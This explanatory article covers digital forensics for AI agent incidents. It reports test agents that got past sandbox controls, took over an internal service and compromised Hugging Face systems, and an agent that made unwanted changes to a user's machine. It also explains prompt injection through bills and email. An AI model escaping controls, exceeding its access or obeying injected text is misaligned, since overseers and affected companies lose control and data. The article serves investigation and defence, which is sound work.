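# Digital Forensics for AI Agent Incidents

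## What digital forensics does and what an AI agent is

Digital forensics is the practice of collecting, preserving and examining computer records so that others can check the examiner's conclusions. Many of its methods come from criminal investigation, but companies and public bodies also use them to investigate breaches of internal rules, reconstruct security incidents and recover lost data. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents now edit code, send email and move money. When an agent does damage, somebody has to establish what it did, on whose instructions and why, and digital forensics is the obvious source of methods for doing this.

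The most common goal of a forensic examination is to understand an event better by finding and analysing the facts related to it, according to Kent, Chevalier and colleagues' *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide also counts a finding that the data support no conclusion yet as a proper result.

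### The stages of an examination

UNODC's *Digital forensics*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, sets out the main models for dividing forensic work into phases. A research workshop in 2001 adapted the FBI's protocol for searching physical crime scenes into a model with seven phases. A successor in 2002 had nine, ending with the return of property to its owner, and the NIST guide has four. The models differ mostly in how finely they divide the work. The NIST guide's collection phase, for instance, includes identification and preservation, and counting those two separately gives six stages.

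Identification means finding out which records exist and who holds them. Outsiders will hold some of them, such as an internet provider that releases its logs only under a court order. Collection means acquiring the records. There is seldom time to take everything, so the examiner ranks sources by their likely value, how soon they will disappear and how much effort each requires. Preservation means keeping the originals unchanged. The examiner computes a digest (a short string derived from the content, which changes if the content does) of the original and of the copy, checks that the digests match, works only on the copy, and logs everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it.

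Examination extracts the relevant items from what may be a very large amount of data. A day's firewall log can hold millions of entries, of which only five might be relevant. Analysis connects the extracted items, as when one log links an event to a machine and another links it to a user account on that machine. Reporting presents the findings and the steps that led to them. If the evidence is consistent with two or more explanations, Kent and colleagues say the analyst should try to prove or disprove each one.

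That last requirement matters a great deal in agent cases. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented but plausible case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the model's training data or corrupted an entry in the document store it consults. Hostile text may have reached it in some other way. The supplier may have changed the model, or the checks on the payment tool may have been too weak. The evidence for each explanation is in a different place, sometimes at another company. An examiner who settles on one explanation at the identification stage will therefore never collect the evidence that would have refuted it.

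### Incident response and debugging

Incident response and debugging use the same logs as forensics, but incident response aims to stop the harm and debugging aims to repair the system. An incident from the summer of 2026 involved both incident response and forensics.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a closed environment with certain safeguards switched off. From 8 July agents running on these models got past the controls and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its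 side on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face and informed the company on 20 July, and disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

Hugging Face's account separates the work of stopping the harm from the forensic analysis. To stop the harm, the company closed the vulnerability, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. For the forensic analysis, it used a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct a timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and distinguish real damage from decoy activity.

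The two can conflict. Rebuilding a machine removes the intruder but also erases the machine's data, unless someone has copied it first. Cutting the power stops an attack but destroys the contents of memory. Kent and colleagues therefore ask responders to contain an incident in a way that reduces the risk sufficiently and, whenever possible, preserves the evidence. OpenAI did something like this on 5 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, when it found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials the same day.

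Debugging and forensics share some tools, and Kent and colleagues list troubleshooting among the uses of forensic techniques. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the forensics of AI systems "evidentiary", meaning that findings must withstand an outside challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. If an agent pays the wrong account, its developer can reword its instructions, run it ten times and see ten correct payments. The fault may well be gone, but these tests don't establish why the original payment went wrong or whether the log from that day is complete and unaltered, and the developer's changes may have made those questions harder to answer. Because nobody knows at the outset which incidents will end in a dispute, the NIST guide's default is to preserve evidence when it is unclear whether anyone will need it.

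### The agent loop, one step at a time

A bill payment shows how an agent works. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines saved runs from AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank. In one run, the agent reads a file containing a bill and then sends money to the account named in it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs. Other agents differ in detail, but their loop is much the same.

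The harness, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from. The context includes standing instructions from the developer, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's request, here to pay a bill stored as a file. The harness could save all of this, along with the version of the instructions in force. In Codex's case, the saved copy would still differ slightly from what the model received, because OpenAI's server arranges the parts into the final prompt and controls the content of the system message.

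Next, the harness calls the model. The server converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens one after another. A useful record of this step includes the model's exact name and version, its settings, the time, and the complete response. Part of that response may be unreadable. For example, Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that it can store and send back, but that only the server can decrypt.

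The response is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. In the bill example, it is a call to read a file. The call has a tool name, arguments and an identifier, all of which are easy to log. A logged call shows which action the model specified, but not that the action took place, because the harness may hold the call for a person's approval, or try it and fail.

The next step is execution, which changes the outside world. The harness runs the command or contacts the service, and can record the start time, duration, exit code and any error. Other systems make their own records too. For example, a bank records a payment in its ledger, which is especially useful as evidence because the agent did not write it.

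Finally, the harness appends the result to the context under the same identifier as the call, so that an examiner can later pair the two, and runs the model again on the longer text. On this second pass, the model reads the bill and issues a new call to send money, with the account number from the bill as an argument. The harness executes the call and appends the confirmation. On the third pass, the model writes a message to the user and stops. The stored sequence of messages, calls and results is the session transcript.

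Longer jobs are harder to examine because the context has a maximum size, called the context window, and an agent may make hundreds of calls to answer one request. When the text approaches the limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, a process called compaction. An examiner who wants to know what was in the model's context at the time of the payment needs both the input and the output of the last compaction, and in Codex's current version part of the output is again encrypted.

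In the case that Yun and colleagues describe, the tool log shows that the account number was in the bill before the transfer and that the agent submitted the same number to the bank. The log can't show whether the user had also named that account, so the examiner needs the user's original request. If the agent explained its payment in writing, the explanation is good evidence of what the agent stated but weaker evidence of anything else. None of these records shows what happened inside the model.

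### Actor, target or instrument

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The definition is deliberately broad and covers three different roles.

An agent is the actor when its own choices cause the damage. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unwanted changes and left the machine unusable. An agent is the target when an outsider subverts it. Security testers, for example, used text in an email to get Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal sensitive user data. An agent is the instrument when it does what a malicious user asks, such as writing deceptive emails tailored to their recipients. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*.

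The harm can look identical in all three cases. If the bill money goes to the wrong account, the agent may have garbled the number, somebody may have doctored the bill, or the user may be a thief who gave the agent that account on purpose. The bank's ledger shows the same transfer each time. Yun and colleagues build their method on a simple check, which searches for the account number in the user's request and in every record the agent had met before the payment. Finding the number in the request suggests that it came from the user, and finding it only in the bill suggests that it came from the bill. If it appears nowhere, it may have come from the model or from an input that nobody saved. None of these results is proof, because a document can contain the number without having influenced the model.

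Roles can also overlap. When an attacker hijacks an agent to steal money, the agent is a target from its owner's point of view and an instrument from the point of view of whoever loses the money. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying single actions instead of whole agents, as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent itself, or indeterminate. An incident at Hugging Face shows why the last category is needed. On 16 July, the company described an attacker who had used either a commercial model with its restrictions broken or an unrestricted open one, so it assumed the agents were someone's instrument. Five days later it emerged that the agents had come from a test in which no one had meant to attack Hugging Face. The log of 17,000 events was enough to build a timeline but did not establish the agents' role.

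### Two differences from ordinary software

Much of the above would hold for any automated payment program. But language models have two properties that such programs lack, and these make the established forensic notions harder to apply.

An agent's decision step is probabilistic. The model samples its output, so the same request can lead to different actions. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, under controlled conditions. When asked to set a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks, which leaves different traces in different places. They attribute such variation to the sampling itself, to small differences in the context the harness assembles, and to outside services whose answers change over time. Configuration files, stored credentials and the directory layout were the same in every run,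 while the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. An examiner can therefore treat a good part of an agent's disk like any other disk. But the part that explains the agent's decisions varies between runs, so a rerun that turns out differently does not refute the original record.

The other difference is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Conventional software treats a bill as data. It reads an amount and an account number from the bill, and nothing printed there can give the program a new task unless the program has a flaw. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the bill in one sequence. Codex attaches a role to each message, such as developer or user, to indicate how much weight its content should have. Bolin describes these roles as an order of priority, which does not strictly separate instructions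 from data. The model may therefore obey a sentence in the bill that is worded as an order. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. The weakness widens the examiner's search at the first stage, because every bill, web page and email that entered the context could have caused what the agent did next.

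## The traces an agent leaves

An agent's records help only an examiner who knows where they are and what they mean. For other kinds of software, researchers publish catalogues of the files each program writes. Gruber and Hilgert made such a catalogue for OpenClaw, in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine and can send emails, control a web browser, manage a calendar and run shell commands. The user writes to it through Telegram, WhatsApp or a similar service.

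### One disk image per action

Gruber and Hilgert first examined OpenClaw's source code to learn where the program might store data. They then set up a Debian Linux virtual machine and carried out one action at a time: installing OpenClaw (version 2026.2.2-3), configuring it, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events, and having it start subagents. After each action they saved an image of the disk. A script compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps. They filtered out the changes the operating system makes on its own, opened the remaining files, and checked the contents against what they had entered.

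If a voice message was the only activity between two images, the files that changed contain its traces. This inference is a little weaker for an agent, because the same request can leave different traces on another run. The catalogue therefore lists places where a trace may be, and finding nothing in them does not prove that the action never happened.

### What each record answers

Suppose an OpenClaw assistant emailed a confidential client list to a stranger on the morning of 10 March. Almost everything specific to the agent is in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The main exception is the runtime log, which OpenClaw writes to a temporary folder.

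The examiner would start with the session transcript, which shows what happened and in what order. Each line is a record with its own identifier and that of a parent record, so the examiner can link records without relying on timestamps alone. The transcript holds messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model's provider returned. A Telegram message also includes the sender's name, handle and account number, which helps establish who asked for the list. A deleted session may be recoverable, because OpenClaw only renames the file and removes it from the index.

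The transcript contains more than the user saw. With some providers, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as the final answer, not the reasoning or the details of tool calls. A user who says they didn't know the assistant had opened the client list may well be telling the truth.

Tool results show whether the email went out. Each result includes the output, the time, an error flag and the identifier of its call. The runtime log uses the same identifiers, so the examiner can check the transcript against the log. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript. This check works only while the log exists, and OpenClaw does not keep it for long.

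The agent's configuration determined what it could do. The main configuration file lists the model, the channels through which people can reach the agent, and its permissions. But the current file shows the settings on the day of the examination, and the examiner needs those from 10 March, the day of the incident. OpenClaw keeps backups of earlier versions, each with the time it was last changed. If the backups date from 3 and 8 March and the current file from 12 March, the 8 March version was probably in force during the incident. Comparing it with the current file shows what someone changed afterward.

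Memory files show what the agent had stored about its user and its work. OpenClaw keeps a daily log, a file of lasting facts, and a profile of the user, all in plain text. A wrong address in one of these files could explain a misdirected email. The standing instructions tell the agent to read the two latest daily logs at the start of a session, and the transcript should show it doing so. OpenClaw inserts the file of lasting facts directly into the prompt, without a tool call.

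These files may also have changed since 10 March. The transcript stores the content of the agent's own edits, so an examiner can often reconstruct an earlier version. But it does not record any changes the user or an intruder made to a memory file in a text editor.

Nobody may have asked for the email that morning. OpenClaw stores the definitions of scheduled jobs in one file and their history, including the time and outcome of every run, in another. A run at nine o'clock with no user message before it suggests a scheduled job, and the examiner must then find out who or what created it. Some jobs run in their own session rather than the main one, so an examiner who reads only the main transcript can miss them.

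An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, which has its own session and transcript. In that transcript the task appears as a message from the "user", although the parent agent wrote it, so someone who read only that file could think a person had asked for the client list. The parent's transcript shows where the request came from, because the tool call that started the subagent includes the task and the new session's identifier. OpenClaw also keeps a register of subagents with their start and end times, but it may clear entries soon after the work is finished.

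### Five classes of trace

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's traces into five classes. Reasoning covers the model's recorded deliberation, and configuration covers what the agent was and what it could do. Knowledge covers what the agent accumulated while running, often by writing notes to itself. Communication covers who exchanged what with the agent and what each side could see. Actions covers what the agent did and the effects of those actions. A transcript belongs to several classes.

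To see whether the scheme fits other systems, they applied it to two studies from 2024. Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis studied ChatGPT's mobile app. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, by Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, covers AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents that work by sending each other messages.

| Class | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
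|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries in the transcript | None; fragments of model replies in memory on some tasks | None; only the model version |
| Configuration | Settings and backups, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions and prompt in a Python script; installed library | Preferences, account details, custom instructions |
| Knowledge | Memory files, user profile, search index | Nothing on disk | Stored conversations |
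| Communication | Messages, attachments, channel settings | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, job histories, subagent records | None | Almost none; generated images appear in the conversation |

Walker and colleagues ran AutoGen on a Windows 10 virtual machine with two agents, one of which stood in for the user. They gave the pair three tasks, such as writing a program to count prime numbers, and stopped each run after three messages. They examined the disk, the memory and the network traffic. They could show when AutoGen was installed and that the machine had contacted OpenAI's servers. The user's opening request was in the script. But they found parts of the model's replies in memory only on some tasks, and concluded that it was difficult to attribute an output to a particular machine. They left open whether an examiner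 could distinguish a person's prompt from an agent's.

The reasoning and actions classes are empty or nearly empty for both systems, but for different reasons. The version of AutoGen that Walker and colleagues tested had no working log because Microsoft had deprecated the logging function. Gruber and Hilgert add that the AutoGen study followed conventional disk, memory and network forensics and did not treat reasoning or structured records of actions as evidence. AutoGen's agents may therefore have done much that left no record, or that left records the study did not look for. The ChatGPT app executed no tools on the phone and ran no scheduled tasks, and the model probably ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so there was little for the phone to record.

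Gruber and Hilgert take the comparison as preliminary support for their scheme, because every AI-related trace in the two studies fitted one of the five classes. The support is modest, since the classes are broad and the comparison hardly tested the two that are most distinctive of agents.

Coding agents are a better test because they act on the machine and keep detailed records. *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex writes each session to a separate file in a folder for that date. According to Intrinsec, a security firm, Codex also keeps a history file with the user's prompts but not the model's replies, so an examiner needs more than this file to reconstruct the conversation. For Anthropic's Claude Code, *Lab Notes* (2026) reports that the session logs show whether the agent started subagents and what they did. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out a log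 format that, like OpenClaw's, uses identifiers to link a session to its parent and a tool call to its result.

Investigators can use such records to reconstruct long runs. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers let 13 Claude Code agents act in a simulated world for 30 hours each and rebuilt a timeline of every run. They took the times from the transcripts, which contained the reasoning, actions, observations and memory edits with a clock time for each. They used the agents' memory files to establish which activities each agent had taken up.

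### What the disk does not hold

A transcript is an incomplete record of what the model received, because OpenClaw does not save the context it assembles for each call to the model. The session index sometimes lists which files went into the prompt and how many characters each contributed, but this list may be missing or describe only the latest state. In the case of the client list, the examiner might have the user's message and the memory files and still not know whether a particular note was in the context when the model chose the address.

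There is also no explicit record of the tools available at a given moment. *FALC* (2026), a life-cycle model of the evidence that AI systems produce, points out that traces of a tool's use show that the AI had access to it. If a tool never appears, the agent may have lacked it or just not used it. The difference matters when the dispute is about whether the agent could have asked for approval first. OpenClaw's runtime log can help, because in Gruber and Hilgert's tests it contained lists of the available tools. These lists do not name a session, so the examiner has to match them to sessions by time, which is risky if two sessions started close together.

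Reasoning is the most fragile class of trace, because the provider decides what to release. OpenClaw stores whatever the provider returns. For Claude and Gemini models, that is a summary and an encrypted block, as in Codex. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they caution against treating a summary as a faithful account of the model's reasoning. They cite tests, some run by the providers, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

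*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) illustrates how much evidence an examiner can lose when a model's reasoning is unavailable. Agents filled in missing code in existing software projects, and two judges checked whether the model stated that it remembered the project's original code. GLM 5.3 was the only model whose reasoning was readable. Its reasoning contained such a statement in 64% of samples, but its ordinary messages never did. For two Claude and two GPT models, the researchers had only the messages, which contained such statements in at most 1% of samples. Those models may have remembered the code just as often, but there is no way to tell from the messages alone.

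### Models that run on the user's own machine

Running the model locally removes the provider but does not necessarily close these gaps. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on a personal computer. An agent can use one of these programs to run its model, though the programs are not agents themselves. Murtuza installed each on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux, entered a fixed script of ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk.

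LM Studio, a desktop application with a chat window, kept all ten prompts and their replies, along with the times and the name of the model. Ollama kept every prompt typed at the command line but none of the replies. With llama.cpp, a prompt included in the command that started the program was saved in the shell's command history. When the user instead typed prompts in interactive mode, after the program had started, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk. A capture of the machine's memory might then be the only source.

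Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of llama.cpp may indicate technical skill and a wish to leave few traces. This is weak evidence, since people also choose it to run a model fast on modest hardware.

Ollama's records omit more of an agent's activity than the test suggests, because agents usually reach their models through a programming interface and Ollama's history file leaves out requests that arrive that way. The server log may contain the full prompts, but only if someone has switched on detailed logging. Murtuza describes a separate LM Studio folder that captures requests from other programs, although the ten-prompt test did not cover it. LM Studio can also display the exact prompt sent to the model after all formatting, a record that OpenClaw lacks. However, it displays the prompt in a live stream, which is lost unless someone saves it at the time.

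One clear advantage of local use for the examiner is that the model is on the disk. Ollama keeps a list of digests for the parts of each model, so the examiner can verify exactly which model was installed. With a hosted model, the examiner relies on the name the provider reported.

### How far the catalogue reaches

Gruber and Hilgert studied one assistant, OpenClaw, on one operating system, and examined only what it wrote to disk. They left out memory, network traffic and companion devices, and did not test how long the traces last. They expect OpenClaw's own files to be the same on other systems, but expect the traces the operating system adds to differ.

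Searching only the disk is most limiting when an agent runs in a short-lived environment that leaves no lasting log. *With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed for such cases. It searches captured memory for messages in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, and uses them to reconstruct the agent's interactions with those tools.

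The software also changes quickly. OpenClaw's code was changing while Gruber and Hilgert were examining it, and Walker and colleagues expected AutoGen's logging to return in a later release. The documentation for the forensic tool IRFlow, *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, lists two folder names for Claude desktop app sessions because Anthropic renamed the folder, and the tool searches both. An examiner who finds an empty folder therefore has to establish which version was running on the day of the incident before concluding that there was no session.

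## Forensic soundness when the system is probabilistic

An examiner must be able to defend how they handled an agent's records. Practitioners call a defensible process "forensically sound". McKemmish (2008), in *When Is Digital Evidence Forensically Sound?*, noted that practitioners used the phrase for anything from copying software to a whole investigation, often to justify a method in an affidavit or expert report. AI agents make this standard harder to meet because it includes an expectation that somebody else can get the same result, and an agent may respond differently to the same request.

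### What "forensically sound" means

In its narrowest sense, forensic soundness means making an exact copy of a disk that others can verify independently, using a process that records any failures. McKemmish pointed out that this suits a running system badly, because the evidence changes while the examiner collects it. His own, broader definition is "a transparent digital forensic process that preserves the original meaning of the data" for use in court. By "transparent" he meant that others can test the process.

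McKemmish proposed four criteria, and an agent's records can fail each of them in their own way.

The first is meaning. A process may change how data looks, for example by showing dates in another format, as long as a reader can still interpret the data correctly. In one of the bank payments that Yun and colleagues examined, the agent gave its source as "in-3", and a separate table showed that "in-3" was the bill it had read. An export without that table would contain no wrong values, but a reader could not tell which document the agent cited.

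The examiner must also identify all errors and explain their effect. If a script skips damaged lines in a transcript, the examiner should report how many it skipped and whether any of them could have recorded a payment. For transparency, the examiner must document the steps, tools and working environment so that an independent person can verify the whole process. The examiner also needs relevant experience, because a specialist in Windows disks may not know that a "user" message in an OpenClaw subagent's transcript comes from the parent agent.

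A 2003 guide from the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) in the United Kingdom, which McKemmish reproduces, sets out four principles. Investigators should not change data that a court may later rely on. Anyone who has to access the original data must be competent to do so and able to explain the consequences. Investigators should record everything they do to the evidence in enough detail for an outsider to check their work and get the same result. The officer in charge is responsible for making sure everyone follows these principles.

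An investigator can easily break the rule against changing data when examining an agent, which is a good reason to work on a copy. Gruber and Hilgert found that early in its startup, OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. An investigator who starts it just to look at its settings may therefore destroy the log of the incident. Asking an agent what it did also changes the evidence, because the question and answer are added to the transcript and the agent may edit its memory files while answering.

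### Integrity, authenticity and admissibility

Soundness describes how the examiner worked, while integrity and authenticity describe the record. A transcript has integrity if nobody has altered it since a stated moment, such as when the examiner copied it. It is authentic if it is what it appears to be, here the record of a particular agent's session. If somebody forges a transcript on Monday and the examiner copies it perfectly on Tuesday, the copy has integrity from Tuesday onwards but was never authentic.

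The court decides whether evidence is admissible. A sound process helps, but the court may still exclude a good copy, for example because the police had no right to seize the computer.

None of these properties guarantees that the content is true. An agent may write "the user approved this payment" when the user did not. A sound process preserves the false statement exactly as written, so the examiner has to check it against the other records.

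### Four requirements for handling evidence

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), sets out four requirements for handling digital evidence: auditability, repeatability, reproducibility and justifiability. It defines repeatability as getting the same test results in the same testing environment, such as the same computer and hard drive. Reproducibility means getting the same results in a different environment, such as with another computer or operator. Police1, a trade publication for police officers, explains auditability as thorough documentation of all actions, methods and tools, and justifiability as the ability to explain and defend them.

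Suppose an examiner runs a script on a copied transcript to extract every call to a bank, and finds 14.

| Requirement | How the examiner can meet it |
|---|---|
| Auditability | Keep the script, its version and a log of the commands |
| Repeatability | Run the script again on the same workstation and get the same 14 calls |
| Reproducibility | Have a colleague find the same 14 calls with other software on another machine |
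| Justifiability | Explain the choice of script and why the transcript was the right place to search |

Police1 describes reproducibility as another expert arriving at the same evidentiary conclusion, which is a more demanding test than the standard's. Two examiners who extract the same 14 calls may still disagree about whether the user authorised one of them. Under the ISO/IEC definition, that disagreement does not make the extraction less reproducible. The standard also does not cover the analysis, admissibility or weight of evidence.

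### Examining, replaying and rerunning

In an agent investigation, "doing it again" can mean re-examining a fixed record, replaying the recorded outputs, or rerunning the model.

Repeating the examination is no harder than with other digital evidence, because the transcript is a file and a search for an account number in it gives the same answer every time. When Yun and colleagues ran searches of this kind on 64 saved actions, a simple matching program gave the correct answer for all of them. Anyone who has the saved records can recompute the answers. In a draft review of the scientific foundations of digital forensics, NIST considers investigation techniques reliable when examiners use them appropriately, because they rest on established computer science. That reasoning applies to copying and searching a transcript, but less clearly to asking a language model to summarise it, since the summary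 may vary.

In a replay, the examiner steps through the recorded model outputs. The simplest way is to read them in order. The examiner can also feed them to a copy of the harness in an isolated environment, using the recorded tool results in place of a live bank. This second method can show whether the harness parsed a payment call correctly, or whether its approval rule should have stopped the payment. A replay does not run the model, so the model's randomness has no effect.

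Replays have other weaknesses. The examiner needs the right version of the harness, its settings and a complete record. If a tool result is missing, the replay cannot get past that point unless somebody makes one up. A successful replay also does not show that the record is authentic, because a consistent forgery will replay without errors.

A rerun queries the model again, so it requires access to the same model, which the provider may have retired, and it may produce a different answer. Even if the answer is the same, the rerun is a new event. It is evidence of what the agent tends to do, whereas the transcript is evidence of what it did during the incident.

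An examiner could combine the two by replaying the steps up to the point where the agent had read the bill, then rerunning only the next step. This keeps variation in the earlier steps out of the test, but it requires the context the model had at that point, which OpenClaw does not save.

### One request, several possible sets of files

Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. In their clearest example, a reminder request produced a scheduled job in some runs and an edit to HEARTBEAT.md, the file of periodic tasks, in others.

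An examiner who looks only at the scheduled jobs could miss a reminder stored in HEARTBEAT.md and wrongly conclude that nobody asked for one. Where the reminder is stored can also affect where later traces appear. The agent handles the tasks in HEARTBEAT.md in its main session, but a scheduled job may run in its own session, with a separate transcript.

Gruber and Hilgert identify three sources of variation, one of which is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the token that leads to a scheduled job has a 70% probability and the one that leads to a file edit has 30%, about three in ten runs on identical input will end in a file edit.

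Results can also vary because the context differs between runs. OpenClaw builds the model's input from memory files and other material that changes over time, and Gruber and Hilgert link the outcome of the reminder request to this input. One test can influence the next. If the agent records in its daily log that it has set a reminder, the next session may begin with that note in the context. Restoring the same disk image before each run removes this effect, though the date and time will still differ unless the examiner also resets the clock.

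The third is the state of the outside world. A web page may have changed since the incident, or a payment service may now reject a transfer it accepted then. Recorded responses can replace the live service only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before, because a new call has no recorded response.

The configuration files and other structural traces stayed the same throughout, so Gruber and Hilgert distinguish the traces of ordinary, rule-based software from traces whose creation depends on the model's choices.

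### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed are not enough

One remedy is to turn off the randomness. Many model services have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model gives each token a score *s* and draws it with probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, they have about 84% and 16% at 0.5. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. Some services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws.

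Yun and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used a seed of 42 wherever the provider supported one. One of the models they used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no seed setting. They caution that these settings do not guarantee deterministic output from a hosted model.

This happens because the settings control the draw but not the calculation of the scores. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions. A provider's server usually processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the server divides the work and therefore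 the order of the additions.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge. An agent may then make a different tool call and leave different files on the disk. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the same random number can select a different token when the probabilities have shifted slightly.

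This limitation comes from how providers usually run models. Someone who controls the hardware and software can avoid it by fixing the order of the calculations, though this usually slows the model. An examiner with a local model on the suspect's own machine therefore has a better chance of getting identical output than one who depends on a hosted service. Differences in the context and the outside world remain in either case.

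Investigators also have good reason not to rerun an incident at temperature zero. If the agent was running at temperature 1, it may have taken an unlikely path. A rerun at temperature zero may never take that path, because the model picks the most likely token at every step. Twenty such reruns would be nearly identical and would reveal very little about the agent as its owner had configured it.

### What reruns can show

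Suppose an agent pays the wrong account. Its developer reruns the task 20 times with the original settings, and the agent pays the right account every time. The developer concludes that the agent could not have made the mistake and that somebody must have tampered with the log.

The reruns do not support this. If the agent makes the mistake with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no mistake in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

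(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The result is therefore compatible with a mistake in up to about 14% of runs. With 100 clean reruns, the upper bound falls to about 3%, and with roughly 300 it falls to 1%. At a 1% error rate, an agent that pays 1,000 bills a day would still make ten wrong payments daily. Investigators also examine runs because they went wrong, so they should expect to see mistakes that rarely recur.

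Reruns can easily miss an event. Yun and colleagues completed 694 test runs in their main series, which covered several models and tasks, and 23 of them (3.3%) ended in an incident under their rules for what the agent was authorised to do. If a single task had that rate, 20 reruns would produce no incident about half the time.

They also tested whether removing a suspected source from the agent's input would prevent an incident. Only one case qualified. They ran it twice with the source and twice without, and no incident occurred in any run. They could not tell whether removing the source had any effect, because the incident did not recur even with the source present. Two runs without an incident leave an upper bound of 78% on the incident rate.

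A rerun is more informative if the mistake recurs, because one wrong payment refutes the claim that the agent could never make one under the tested conditions. However, the rerun does not prove that the original payment went wrong in the same way.

Reruns are most useful for comparing conditions, but there have to be enough of them. In a separate test, Yun and colleagues compared three versions of a hostile text, with 18 runs each. They counted no incidents with the first version, one with the second and three with the third. If the first and third versions were equally effective, all three incidents would still come from the third by chance about 11% of the time, so the difference between them is not clear. All four incidents also involved the same model and task, so the test provides little evidence about other agents.

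A comparison also needs repeated runs under unchanged conditions, to show how much the results vary on their own. In a later experiment, Yun and colleagues gave language models the same evidence with different identifiers, and some answers changed. Because they had only one answer per condition, they could not tell whether the new identifiers had caused the changes or the answers would have varied anyway.

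*Method validation in digital forensics* (2024), guidance published by the UK government, describes validation as showing that a method is fit for its specific purpose. By that standard, reruns may be fit for estimating how often an agent does something, provided the examiner has restored the relevant conditions, but they are unfit for establishing what it did on a particular occasion. The guidance adds that courts in England and Wales consider the extent and quality of the data behind an expert's opinion. An expert who relies on reruns should therefore report how many there were, how their conditions differed from the original, and how many had an unclear outcome. Unclear outcomes can be common; in one follow-up, Yun and colleagues could not classify 22 of 48 runs.

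### The argument that agent evidence is unsound

Somebody who wants to keep an agent's transcript out of a case could argue as follows:

1. Evidence is forensically sound only if an independent examiner can reproduce the result.
2. An agent's action is the result of running a model.
3. Nobody can be sure of reproducing that result, even with the same request and the same settings.
4. Therefore, evidence of an agent's action is not forensically sound.

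For hosted models, the third premise is true, but the argument fails because "result" means different things in the first and second premises. Under the ACPO principle, a third party should be able to examine the processes that investigators applied to the evidence and achieve the same result. McKemmish likewise asks that the forensic process be reproducible. Neither standard requires repeating the original event. An examiner can study the record of an agent's decision without regenerating the decision, just as a court can accept a video of a car crash that nobody can repeat.

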